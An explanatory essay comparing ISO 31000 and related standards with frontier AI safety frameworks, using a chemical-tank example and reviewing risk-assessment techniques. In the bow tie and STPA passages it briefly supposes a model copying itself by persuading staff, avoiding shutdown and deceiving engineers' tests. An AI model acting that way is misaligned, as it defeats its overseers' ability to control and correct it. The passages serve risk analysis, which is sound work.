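# ISO 31000 risk management as a model for frontier AI risk frameworks

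## What ISO 31000 is and how its process works

ISO 31000 is an international guideline on managing risk. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a worldwide federation of national standards bodies, published the first edition in 2009 and the current one in 2018. The guideline is about 16 pages long and covers any kind of risk in any kind of organisation. According to ISO's catalogue page for the current edition, *Risk management* (2018), organisations may use it as a benchmark and auditors may draw on it, but nobody can be certified for following it.

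Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Several companies that build such models have published frontier safety frameworks, policies specifying which model capabilities trigger which safeguards (Anthropic calls its own a Responsible Scaling Policy). People compare these frameworks with ISO 31000 to see which steps of ordinary risk management the companies have adopted and which they have skipped.

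### The definition of risk

BSI's *Risk management* (2018), the British printing of the current text, defines only eight terms. The first and most important is risk, defined as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An effect is a deviation in either direction from what the organisation expects, so a new product that might sell far better than forecast is a risk, and so is a warehouse that might burn down. Many safety standards use the word only for harm.

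Most of the other definitions split a risk into parts. Take an invented firm that stores a chemical in an ageing steel tank.

| Term | Meaning | For the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Risk source | Something that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination | Corrosion in the tank wall |
| Event | An occurrence, or a change in circumstances | A leak |
| Consequence | An outcome of the event that affects objectives | A $5 million cost to the firm |
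| Likelihood | The chance of something happening | 2% a year |
| Control | A measure that maintains or changes the risk | A yearly inspection |

ISO 31000 deliberately defines likelihood more broadly than mathematical probability. It includes both a frequency drawn from thirty years of tank records and an engineer's opinion that a leak is "unlikely". An event can also be something that fails to happen, such as a valve not closing. ISO 31000 also warns that controls may not work as intended, as when an inspector misses a crack.

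The eight terms also include "stakeholder", which means anyone who can affect a decision, is affected by it, or believes they are. Stakeholders therefore include the people who live next to the tank.

### Principles and management framework

In BSI's text, the purpose of risk management is "the creation and protection of value", and eight principles describe good practice. Risk management should be part of every activity, have a consistent structure, and suit the particular organisation. Stakeholders should have a say early enough for their knowledge to be used, decisions should rest on the best available information, with allowance for its limits, and managers should remember that human behaviour and culture influence every stage. Risk management should also be dynamic and continually improved, because risks appear, change and vanish.

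Hardly anyone would object to the eight principles, but an organisation can agree with them all and still not know what to do next. Most of the document covers the arrangements and procedure for putting them into practice.

ISO calls the arrangements the framework. It starts with leadership. Top management issues a policy, provides resources, assigns authority, and establishes how much and what type of risk the organisation may take. Integration means making risk management part of ordinary governance and operations. To design the framework, managers study the organisation and its surroundings and identify risk owners, the people who have the authority to manage a risk and are accountable for it. Implementation largely means finding out who makes the organisation's decisions, when and where, and changing how they make them where necessary. Managers then periodically evaluate whether the arrangements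 are working, and improve them.

The framework also makes top management accountable for managing risk, and oversight bodies, such as a board of directors, accountable for overseeing how management does so. Oversight bodies are usually expected to understand the risks the organisation faces, make sure that the systems for managing those risks operate, and check that the risks are appropriate given the objectives. So the manager who wants to keep the tank in service should not be the only person who judges whether that is reasonable. This protection is limited because ISO 31000 refers to oversight bodies "where applicable", so a firm with no separate board can still follow the guideline.

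The word "framework" means something different in ISO 31000 than it does in frontier AI safety. A frontier safety framework is mainly a set of thresholds and safeguards. In ISO 31000, those belong to the process, which is how an organisation deals with particular risks. A company could have detailed thresholds and still lack most of what ISO means by a framework.

### The process

The usual diagram of the process is a sequence, though the drafters note that in practice people go back and forth between the steps.

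The organisation first sets the scope, context and criteria. The scope specifies which activities the process covers, over what period, and with what exclusions. The context is the organisation's environment, both external (law, technology, outsiders' expectations) and internal (culture, resources, contracts). The internal context matters partly because the organisation itself can be a source of risk.

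The first edition of the standard, ISO's *Risk management* (2009), defines risk criteria as "terms of reference against which the significance of a risk is evaluated". An organisation should write them down before it assesses any risks. They should reflect its values, objectives, resources and obligations, and take some account of stakeholders' views. The organisation also has to decide how to measure consequences and likelihood, and how to treat several risks that occur together or in sequence. The tank's owner decides to use expected loss, the chance of a loss multiplied by its size, and sets a limit of $50,000 a year.

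ISO 31000:2018 describes risk criteria as "dynamic" and encourages organisations to amend them if necessary. This is sensible when circumstances change, but the standard has no rule against a firm moving its limit after an awkward result.

Risk assessment comes next, and it has three stages: identification, analysis and evaluation.

In identification, people find, recognise and describe the risks that might help or hinder the organisation's objectives. They should include risks whose sources lie outside the organisation's control, and look for signs of emerging risks, for gaps in their own knowledge and for their own biases. For the tank, the engineers might list corrosion, overfilling, an earthquake and a reversing lorry. To keep the arithmetic simple, we will assume that only corrosion matters.

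Analysis means trying to understand each risk's sources, likelihood and consequences, how well the existing controls work, and how confident the analysts are in their answers. It can use words, numbers or both. The firm's analysts put the chance of a leak at 2% a year and its cost to the firm at $5 million, so the expected loss is 0.02 × $5 million, or $100,000 a year.

ISO 31000 says little about highly uncertain events with severe consequences, the case that matters most for frontier AI. It notes that such events can be hard to quantify, which can be a problem, and advises combining several techniques. Those techniques are in a companion standard, IEC 31010, the only entry in ISO 31000's bibliography. ISO 31000 on its own therefore gives an analyst a list of things to consider but almost no method for estimating them.

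Risk evaluation compares the results of the analysis with the criteria. It can lead to any of five decisions: to do nothing further, consider treatment options, analyse the risk further, maintain the existing controls, or reconsider the objectives. The expected loss from the tank is twice the limit, so the firm considers treatment. If the 2% had been little more than a guess, further analysis might have been the better choice. If the firm had barely needed the chemical, it might have reconsidered whether to store it.

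AI developers use "evaluation" to mean a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can find and exploit a software flaw. In ISO terms, the result is one input to risk analysis, along with estimates of who might misuse the model and how well the safeguards would hold. The equivalent at the tank is an ultrasonic reading of the steel's thickness. The reading is important, but somebody still has to work out what it implies for the chance of a leak, and then decide whether that chance is tolerable. ISO calls that last step risk evaluation, and a company could run hundreds of model evaluations without doing it.

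Treatment is the choice of a response and the work of carrying it out. ISO lists seven options, which an organisation may combine:

- avoid the risk by not starting or not continuing the activity (stop storing the chemical);
- take or increase the risk to pursue an opportunity (store more of it, to supply a new customer);
- remove the source of the risk (replace the corroded tank);
- change the likelihood (repair the wall);
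- change the consequences (build a barrier that contains a spill);
- share the risk (buy insurance);
- retain the risk by informed decision (carry on, in full knowledge of the figures).

The firm repairs the wall, which cuts the chance of a leak to 0.5% a year and the expected annual loss to 0.005 × $5 million, or $25,000. That is under the limit, so the firm retains the remaining risk. The firm can compare the $75,000 annual reduction in expected loss with the price of the repair, but ISO 31000 says that the case for a treatment should also take into account the organisation's obligations, its voluntary commitments and the views of stakeholders. A written treatment plan records why the firm chose the repair, who is accountable for it, what it will cost, when the work will finish and how the firm will measure success.

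The $25,000 is the firm's estimate of the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after treatment. ISO added in 2009 that residual risk can include risks nobody has identified. This is easy to forget once there is a figure, but the firm's estimate covers only the leak it thought of.

Under the 2018 text, if no treatment is good enough, the organisation should record the risk and keep it under review. The organisation can always stop the activity, which is the first of the seven options, but the guideline does not require this.

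ISO 31000 also does not prescribe expected loss as the measure of risk. The organisation decides how to determine the level of risk, and its choice can change what it has to do. Suppose the tank's owner has only $4 million in reserves, so a leak would bankrupt it. It might then accept no more than a 0.1% chance a year of losing more than $4 million. The repaired tank's 0.5% chance is five times that limit. A firm using expected loss could stop after the repair, while a firm using this limit would still need a containment barrier or a new tank, even though both had followed ISO 31000 and started from the same facts.

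Communication and consultation continue throughout the process. Communication means telling people about the risk and the reasons for decisions, while consultation means getting their views before a decision is made. ISO's 2009 definitions describe consultation as "an input to decision making, not joint decision making", so the tank's neighbours can give their views but cannot veto the decision. The 2018 edition omits that phrase but does not give them a veto either.

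Monitoring and review should cover every stage of the process, and it should be clear who is responsible for them. In the tank example, the organisation would measure the wall again in later years, because the 0.5% figure is valid only while the repair lasts. The organisation also documents the process and reports on it to managers, oversight bodies and other interested parties. It may consider how sensitive the information is, so a firm can follow the guideline without publishing its assessment.

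### The 2009 and 2018 editions, and the draft of a third

According to Continuity Forum's *Revision of ISO 31000 Risk Management Guidelines*, the committee responsible for the 2018 revision, ISO/TC 262, decided on a limited revision in September 2013 but concluded in March 2015 that it needed a fuller one. ISO lists the main changes in the foreword: a review of the principles, more emphasis on leadership by top management and on integration, more emphasis on repeating the process as knowledge grows, and a shorter text. The redline version of ISO's *Risk management* (2018), which marks the changes from the 2009 text, also has a separate clause on integration and drops an annex on the attributes of "enhanced risk management".

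The definition of risk stayed the same word for word, but the number of defined terms fell from more than two dozen to eight. Risk criteria, risk evaluation and residual risk no longer have formal definitions, although the ideas remain in the description of the process. A separate vocabulary, ISO 31073, followed in 2022. JSA's *ISO/TC 262（リスクマネジメント）規格開発動向* (2025), a Japanese list of the committee's standards, includes it along with a 2023 specification on managing emerging risks.

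In the 2009 edition, the purpose of risk analysis included determining the "level of risk", which ISO defined as a combination of consequences and their likelihood. Under the 2018 edition, analysts need to determine this level only "where appropriate". The change makes the standard easier to apply to risks that are hard to quantify, but it also makes it easier for organizations to meet the standard without quantifying any risks.

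ISO also intended the first edition to harmonise the risk management processes in existing and future standards, an aim that is relevant to AI. It listed developers of standards and codes of practice among the intended readers, and meant them to draw on the document.

A working group of the committee ISO/TC 262 is drafting a third edition of ISO 31000. Work began on 11 October 2024, according to the German standards body DIN's project page, *Risk management*. ISO lists a formal liaison between ISO/TC 262 and the ISO/IEC committee on artificial intelligence, which gives each access to the other's documents. The comment period on a committee draft closed on 1 March 2026, according to the Serbian standards body ISS's page, *Risk management*. In June, ISO's own project page, *Risk management*, still listed the draft at that stage.

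The next step is a draft international standard, which at least 75% of voting national bodies must approve before a vote on a final draft. ISO's lists of draft international standards for June (ISO, 2026) and July (ISO, 2026) do not include ISO 31000. With both votes still to come, the 2018 edition remains current.

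## Whose losses count as risk, and how AI standards answer

After the repair, the tank has a 0.5% chance of leaking in any year, and the firm estimates its own expected loss at $25,000 a year. Suppose a leak would also cost the people living next to the tank $40 million in illness, ruined homes and contaminated land. Their expected loss is 0.005 × $40 million, or $200,000 a year, which is eight times the firm's. The firm's estimate leaves this out because the firm chose to measure only its own financial losses, which ISO 31000 allows.

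The omission can change what the firm does. Suppose a containment barrier would cost $50,000 a year and prevent 90% of the damage from a leak. It would save the firm only $22,500 a year, so the firm would lose money on it. But it would also save the neighbours $180,000 a year, which makes the total benefit about four times the cost.

With AI the gap could be far larger. If a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of helping someone start a pandemic that killed 10 million people, almost none of whom had ever used the model, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths a year. If the company that built it were worth $500 billion, it could lose no more than that, so its own expected loss would be at most $50 million a year. A company of that size might well treat that as an ordinary business cost.

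### Two senses of risk

Safety engineers use the definition of risk in ISO/IEC Guide 51, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote for people who draft safety standards. The guide defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, regardless of whose health or property it is.

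The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, uses the same definition. The European Commission's *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024) explains that the Act follows other EU product law and Guide 51, and contrasts this definition with those based on the effect of uncertainty.

| | ISO 31000 | Guide 51 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Good or bad deviations from objectives | Harm only |
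| Whose losses count | Anyone's, if they bear on the organisation's objectives | Anyone's |
| Basis for judging what is acceptable | The organisation's own criteria, with some account of stakeholders' views | The current values of society |
| The repaired tank | $25,000 a year, as the firm chose to measure it | Includes the neighbours' $200,000 a year |

The safety sense of risk has a drawback: it leaves out benefits. A model's potential to speed up the search for new medicines is not a "risk" under Guide 51, so somebody has to weigh it separately. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) describes how manufacturers in established sectors such as medical devices do this. They first reduce the risks, then show that the benefits outweigh whatever risk remains. ISO 31000 counts both possible gains and possible losses as risk. This is convenient when the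 same people get both, but less so when the company keeps much of the gain and strangers bear most of the loss.

### Can a firm follow ISO 31000 and still neglect outsiders?

The argument that it can runs as follows:

1. ISO 31000 measures risk against the organisation's objectives.
2. The losses in an AI catastrophe would fall mostly on people outside the organisation.
3. ISO 31000 does not require the organisation's objectives to give those people's losses their full weight.
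4. So a company can follow ISO 31000 and still underweight a catastrophe.

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, published in 2024 by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), makes a similar point about international AI standards. It says that these standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations using AI, and that there are "fundamental differences" between doing that and addressing the risks AI systems pose to individuals. The paper considers which standards could support the AI Act, which exists to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Its finding is about the purpose of the standards, since it did not study whether companies that follow ISO standards cause more harm.

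A firm can make public safety an objective. If the tank's owner adopts "no neighbour comes to harm" as one of its aims, the $40 million becomes a consequence under ISO's definition. Under ISO 31000, firms should also weigh their obligations and stakeholders' views, so a conscientious firm could follow the guideline and build the barrier.

This reply answers the claim that ISO 31000 makes firms ignore outsiders, but it doesn't refute premise 3, which is only that firms don't have to count outsiders' losses in full. An AI company might want both to prevent catastrophic misuse and to release its next model before a competitor does. If another month of testing would help prevent misuse but hurt the company's chances of releasing first, ISO 31000 gives managers a procedure for making and recording the decision, but no rule about which objective should take priority. Consultation is a weak safeguard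 here because the people consulted have no veto, and nobody can consult most of the possible victims of a pandemic.

Liability can make a firm count some of the outsiders' losses as its own. If the tank's owner had to compensate its neighbours in full, a leak would cost it $45 million, and its expected loss would be $225,000 a year, far above its limit of $50,000. But if everything the firm owns is worth $15 million, it can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is $75,000 a year, a third of the total. In general, the larger the harm relative to the firm, the smaller the share of it that liability makes the firm count, which is a serious weakness when the harm is a catastrophe.

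Some of ISO's treatment options also do more for the firm than for its neighbours. If the firm insures itself against its own $5 million loss, it has shared its risk in the ISO sense, but a leak is just as likely as before and would harm the neighbours just as much.

So "can" is enough only for a firm that already wants to protect outsiders or has to, for example because of the legal duties some governments now place on frontier developers.

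Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher, argued in *The flaws of the ISO 31000 conceptualisation of risk* (2017) that the standard's definition of risk is unclear and should not depend on objectives. Aven prefers to define risk by the consequences of an activity for something that people value, together with the uncertainty about those consequences. By that definition, the neighbours are at risk from the tank whether or not the firm has any objective concerning them, which seems closer to what most people mean by "risk".

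Matthew Leitch made broader complaints in a 2010 review of the first edition for the journal *Risk Analysis*. He argued that the standard was unclear, led to illogical decisions, was impossible to comply with, and contained little on probability, data and models. The lack of clarity matters most here, because a firm can claim to follow the standard whether or not it counts its neighbours' losses. The 2018 edition is shorter, but it kept the definition of risk that Aven criticised.

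### ISO/IEC 23894

ISO and IEC published guidance on AI risk, ISO/IEC 23894, in February 2023. It follows the clause structure of ISO 31000:2018, and readers need both documents because many of its clauses are a single sentence referring them back to the older text. CEN-CENELEC's *Information technology* (2024), the European printing, includes a table of ISO 31000's eight principles, with AI-specific guidance for five of them and nothing added for the other three.

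Much of this guidance is sensible. Organisations should keep an inventory of where they develop or use AI. They should expect risks to change, because some systems keep learning after release, and allow for the shortage of historical data about a new technology. Developers should track how customers use their systems, although contracts and intellectual property can limit what they find out. When an AI system replaces an older one, the organisation can compare the two and examine which risks the change transfers. Annexes list common objectives and sources of risk, and show by example how the process fits the life cycle of an AI system.

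The standard keeps the ISO sense of risk, including on whose losses count. A note warns that other standards use "risk" only for negative outcomes and that the difference often causes confusion. The standard also says that AI can affect more people than an organisation first expects, including "other parts of a society", and that developers should examine effects on privacy, employment and human rights. A company that did all this would learn a good deal about the harm it might cause to outsiders, but it would still judge the importance of that harm by its own criteria.

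CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards organisations, adopted the text unchanged in February 2024. In May, however, the European Commission listed several mismatches with the AI Act, including the text's definition of risk, its focus on organisations instead of products, and its emphasis on guidance over requirements.

### NIST's framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) borrowed ISO's wording but counted more people's losses. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) is a voluntary guide for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. The framework's definition of risk, given in *Framing Risk* (2023), combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences. NIST credits ISO 31000 for the idea that consequences can be good or bad, but adds that harm can fall on individuals, communities, society, the environment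 and the planet, as well as on organisations. The tank's neighbours would count under this definition even if the firm had no objective about them.

NIST is also firmer than ISO 31000 about the worst cases. It says that if a system presents unacceptable risks, for instance because "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment should stop safely until people can manage the risks sufficiently. Under ISO 31000, an organisation that has no adequate treatment for a risk need only record it and keep it under review.

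However, NIST does not prescribe how much risk is tolerable. It defines risk tolerance as the readiness of an organisation, or of another party involved with AI, to bear risk "in order to achieve its objectives". But NIST also notes that residual risk directly affects users and communities, so the company can end up deciding how much risk other people will bear. The wider definition of harm seemed to solve this problem. NIST concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where nobody has worked out how much risk is tolerable.

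The framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST published a table, called a crosswalk, that matches these functions to the clauses of ISO/IEC 23894. Those clauses follow ISO 31000, so the crosswalk also shows roughly how the functions correspond to the older standard.

| NIST function | Purpose | Main ISO counterparts |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Build a culture of risk management | Leadership, integration and design of the framework |
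| Map | Understand the context and identify risks | Scope, context and criteria; risk identification; risk analysis |
| Measure | Assess, analyse and track the risks | Criteria; identification of controls; parts of risk analysis; risk evaluation; monitoring |
| Manage | Set priorities and act | Risk treatment; implementation; monitoring |

The two frameworks correspond only loosely. Risk analysis and the setting of risk criteria each appear under both map and measure. What ISO calls risk evaluation falls under measure, alongside work that AI developers would call testing.

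NIST identifies one clause of the ISO/IEC process, on communication and consultation, that does not map onto its framework. This gap matters because consultation is the main way for outsiders to be heard under ISO's approach. It is narrowed by a related clause, on establishing arrangements for communication and consultation, which does map to the framework's Govern function.

The crosswalk also obscures the difference that matters most here, which is whose losses count. It pairs ISO/IEC's "assessment of consequences" with NIST's map and measure functions as if they were equivalent. A firm could complete the ISO/IEC step by assessing only the effects on its own objectives, but under NIST's definition it would have to consider harm to anyone.

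Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, first published a profile in 2023 that adapts NIST's framework to general-purpose AI models. The profile adds guidance for developers under each of the framework's functions, including setting limits on unacceptable risk and considering catastrophic effects on society.

NIST is revising the framework, and version 1.0 remains available. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of these changes concerns the definition of risk, though NIST has not yet published the new text.

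### The European standard for the AI Act

The European joint committee on AI, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, has drafted its own risk management standard, prEN 18228. It declined to develop the standard with ISO and IEC because of the "specificities of the European context", according to the European Trade Union Confederation's (ETUC) *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024).

The draft takes the opposite position from ISO 31000 on whose losses count. According to its scope, as printed in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, it is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". It takes its definition of risk from Guide 51 and leaves ISO 31000 to an informative annex. It also changes Guide 51's definition of harm, adding interference with fundamental rights and removing damage to property or the environment unless that damage can injure people or interfere with their rights. If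 the tank were an AI system, the neighbours' illness would count as harm, but damage to a garden shed might not.

Yet the draft specifies no acceptable levels of risk. It leaves them to the provider, the company that puts the AI system on the market, which must set objective criteria. Pouget and Zuhdi found in 2024 that European standard setters were reluctant to set limits for risks to fundamental rights because they felt they lacked the expertise and the authority. They also found that ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and NIST's framework all call for criteria on such risks but give no meaningful guidance on how to set them. The European draft makes progress by specifying whose harm a company must count, but a company could still count everyone's harm and accept too much of it.

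The European Commission's request for standards also has limited reach over frontier AI. It covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or medical devices, but not the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. According to the JRC, the standards should still apply where a high-risk system includes a general-purpose model.

The committee finished the draft in December 2025 and sent it to the European Commission, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The formal enquiry, in which national standards bodies comment and vote, opened on 7 May 2026. Germany's public comment period ran from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). iTeh Standards gives 30 March 2027 as the publication date.

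That date could slip. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that allows the committee to skip the final vote after a positive enquiry and leave comments for the next version. But a companion draft on quality management failed to win enough support at its enquiry, which closed in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments. Even after publication, the European Commission must review the standard and list it in the EU's Official Journal before companies that follow it are legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

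## Finding and estimating catastrophic risks at an AI company

A company that counts everyone's losses still has to find out what could go wrong and how likely it is. The methods for doing this are described in IEC 31010, the companion standard to ISO 31000, rather than in ISO 31000 itself. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) searched IEC 31010 for methods that could help companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at least as well as people on a wide variety of cognitive tasks.

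### Ten techniques from other industries

Koessler and Schuett started with the techniques in IEC 31010 and looked for more in finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They found more than 100, although IEC 31010 contained most of the popular ones.

They dropped any technique that neglects unlikely but extreme events, and any that works only for business risks, because an AI catastrophe would affect all of society. They also dropped techniques for ensuring that people perform routine tasks reliably, and many developed for hardware, because they did not expect a catastrophe to start with a slip in a routine task or a broken machine. Among the rest, they prioritized techniques that can handle interactions between events, combine different people's views and clarify how the future might go.

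Koessler and Schuett said that companies should reconsider the techniques for routine tasks if employees started overseeing dangerous AI systems. This may already be happening, since the safeguards in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, include monitoring the use of its models inside the company and reviewing changes to code. To the extent that people do this work, tired reviewers could miss problems.

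| Step | Technique | What people do | Strength of recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Scenario analysis | Imagine several futures and look for the risks in each | Recommended |
| Identification | Fishbone method | Work backwards from an undesired event to its causes | Recommended |
| Identification | Risk typologies and taxonomies | Sort known risks into categories and look for gaps | Strongly recommended |
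| Analysis | Causal mapping | Draw how causes and consequences influence one another | Recommended |
| Analysis | Delphi technique | Collect expert forecasts over several anonymous rounds | Strongly recommended |
| Analysis | Cross-impact analysis | Ask experts how each event would change the chance of the others | Encouraged |
| Analysis | Bow tie analysis | Map the causes, consequences and controls of one event | Recommended |
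| Analysis | System-theoretic process analysis | Look for ways in which a system's controls could fail to keep it safe | Encouraged |
| Evaluation | Checklists | Answer standard questions before a decision | Encouraged |
| Evaluation | Risk matrices | Rank risks by likelihood and consequence | Strongly recommended |

In a scenario analysis, a group picks a few forces that will shape the future and combines them. For an AI company, two such forces might be whether competitors let anyone download their best models and whether governments regulate strictly, which together give four possible futures. In the one with free downloads and weak regulation, the company's own safeguards would matter less, since a criminal could use a competitor's model. The group can also work through emergencies, such as a leaked model, so that the company has a plan ready. The method has no rule for choosing the forces,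 and there is little evidence that the futures it produces come true.

The Delphi technique collects forecasts from a panel of experts, usually over two to four rounds. Before training a model, a company could tell the panel the planned architecture, data and computing power, and ask how likely it is that the model could help someone make a pathogen. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons. The company circulates the answers without names, and the experts revise theirs. Suppose four experts say 2% and one says 40%, because the training data include laboratory protocols that the others overlooked. The first answers average 9.6%, but the panel might settle on 30% after reading the fifth expert's reason.

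The evidence for Delphi is fairly good on near-term questions and known quantities, where it usually beats averages of individual forecasts and unstructured discussion. Koessler and Schuett found only one study of its long-term accuracy, about the mental health profession in the United States. Its participants correctly predicted whether 14 of 18 scenarios would occur over 30 years. This is limited evidence of how well Delphi predicts unprecedented events, and Koessler and Schuett advise companies not to take Delphi results at face value.

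A bow tie analysis starts with one undesired event in the middle of a page, say a model copying itself during training. On the left, the analysts write the causes, such as the model persuading an employee to give it access to more hardware, and the controls that should stop them, such as requiring several people to approve access. On the right, they write the consequences, such as copies that the company cannot switch off, and the controls that should limit the damage, such as software that detects copies. If a cause or consequence has no control next to it, the company has found a gap in its controls.

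The diagram treats each path as a separate line, which can mislead. If two people must approve access and each wrongly does so 1 time in 100, both will do so 1 time in 10,000, provided their mistakes are independent. But if any message that fools one would also fool the other, the figure is closer to 1 in 100.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) deals better with interactions, and Koessler and Schuett included it even though IEC 31010 does not list it. Analysts name the loss they want to prevent (the model escapes human control) and the states that could lead to it (the model gains internet access, or avoids shutdown). They then draw who or what controls the model, which actions the controllers can take, and what feedback they get. For each action, they ask what would happen if a controller failed to take it, took it in the wrong circumstances, took it at the wrong time, or stopped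 too soon. For example, engineers might fail to shut down a model because its deception keeps their tests from showing anything wrong. This could happen even if the engineers followed the procedure and the tests ran as designed. STPA takes a lot of time to learn and apply, so Koessler and Schuett recommend starting with bow ties and saving STPA for complicated issues.

In a 2023 survey of 51 experts from AGI companies, universities and civil society, cited by Koessler and Schuett, 98% agreed that AGI companies should assess risks before deploying a model, and 94% that they should do so before training one. These figures don't show whether the ten techniques would work, and Koessler and Schuett did not try them out at a company. They say that the techniques are not sufficient for catastrophic risks from AI, and that companies also need methods made for AI, such as model evaluations.

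### The trouble with risk matrices

The strong recommendation of risk matrices is the most questionable of the ten. A risk matrix is a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of consequence along the other, typically three to five of each. The company puts each risk in a cell, which determines the risk's priority. Tony Cox, an American risk analyst, argued in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a matrix can give very different risks the same rating, and can even rate the larger of two risks lower.

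Both problems are severe for catastrophic risks. For example, a matrix cell for "1% to 10%" and "a million deaths or more" includes both a 1% chance of a million deaths and a 10% chance of a billion deaths. The first risk amounts to 10,000 expected deaths and the second to 100 million, which is 10,000 times as many, but the matrix gives them the same rating.

The matrix ranks a 1.1% chance of 1.1 million deaths above a 0.9% chance of 2 billion, because both have the same consequence rating but the first is in the 1% to 10% likelihood band and the second is in the band below. Yet the first comes to about 12,000 expected deaths and the second to 18 million. Cox showed that matrices can do worse than random choice when more severe risks tend to be less likely, as is usual with disasters.

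Koessler and Schuett warn that the steps on the consequence scale may be unequal, which can lead users to make invalid comparisons, and that a rating depends on how finely the company divides its risks. A 5% chance of an AI-assisted pandemic belongs in the 1% to 10% band. If the company instead lists ten routes to the same pandemic at 0.5% each, all ten fall in the band below, though the overall danger is the same. They advise describing all risks at a similar level of detail. They also suggest adding a "global" category above "catastrophic", giving consequence more weight than likelihood, and rating vulnerability instead of likelihood when the likelihood is too uncertain.

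These changes would help, because if every band covered a factor of ten, including those at the top, two risks in one cell could differ by at most a factor of 100. But a company that can estimate likelihood and severity to within a factor of ten could also multiply those estimates directly and avoid the reversals that bands cause. A matrix seems reasonable for deciding which risks to study first, but it is a poor basis for deciding that a catastrophic risk is acceptable.

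### What company frameworks do instead

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares the frontier safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta with ISO 31000 and related standards. ISO 31000 describes a process for finding risks, whereas the frameworks mostly start from a preset list, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. Several companies mention red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, but they seldom explain how it would reveal a risk missing from the list. Meta goes further than most by using threat scenarios and workshops with outside experts.

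To analyse the risks on the list, the companies rely heavily on model evaluations, and Ziosi and colleagues found that they tend to leave unclear how a test result translates into likelihood and severity. Suppose a new model correctly answers 70% of a set of hard questions about growing viruses. To get from there to a likelihood, somebody has to estimate how many groups would try to start a pandemic, how much the model would help them, and how often the safeguards would stop them. Say that:

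- ten groups try each year;
- each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without the model;
- the model's help triples that chance;
- one group in ten gets past the safeguards.

The model then adds 10 × 0.0002 × 0.1 = 0.0002, or a 1 in 5,000 chance of a pandemic each year. If a pandemic would kill a million people, that is 200 expected deaths a year. These figures are made up, and the real ones would be hard to estimate. But the test score is evidence about only one of them, how much the model helps, so a company that stops at the score skips most of the analysis.

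The frameworks are ahead of the standards in some respects. Anthropic and Microsoft use a preliminary assessment to decide whether a model needs a more thorough one, a step that general standards rarely include. When Google DeepMind tests a model, it tries to give it the kind of software tools that others will probably add later, so that the test does not understate the model's abilities. Some frameworks also include outside testing, reporting of serious incidents, and safeguards such as staged release that ISO/IEC 23894 rarely covers. Companies can also revise their frameworks at any time, while ISO reviews its standards every five years.

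In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. They also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

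| Part of risk management | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |

No company scored above 10% on looking for new kinds of risk, and none published likelihood or severity scores for the risks it had modelled. The top scores were lower for analysis and evaluation than for any other category. Stelling and colleagues suggest this may be because companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while people are still developing methods for analysing frontier AI risks.

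The scores measure written commitments, so they don't reflect careful work that a company may do without promising it, or promises that it may break. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual public summary of a model's testing, despite a commitment to share evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational, so a low score partly reflects how young the field is. Their organisation, SaferAI, also contributed to the third-ranked framework, from the Emirati company G42. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy they had scored, so its 34% is for an older version.

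### Estimating something that has never happened

A critic could still doubt that better risk assessment techniques would help much. Aviation and nuclear power became safer by learning from accidents, and there has been no AI catastrophe to learn from.

A few years without a catastrophe is also weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of a catastrophe is *p* a year, the chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For four years, this is below 5% only if *p* is above 53%, so at the usual 95% level of confidence, four years without a catastrophe rule out only annual chances higher than that. Ruling out annual chances above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe. The calculation also assumes that the technology stays the same, but companies release new models every few months.

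Nuclear engineers get round this by breaking an accident down into component failures, measuring how often each component fails, and combining the rates in a diagram called a fault tree. Koessler and Schuett think that fault trees alone may be too simple for AI, because they reduce a catastrophe to a chain of yes-or-no events, whereas the causes would be technical, economic and political and would affect one another. The pandemic calculation is a crude chain of this sort. A company can measure at least one part of it, the rate at which testers get past the safeguards. It is much less clear what the parts would be for a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend.

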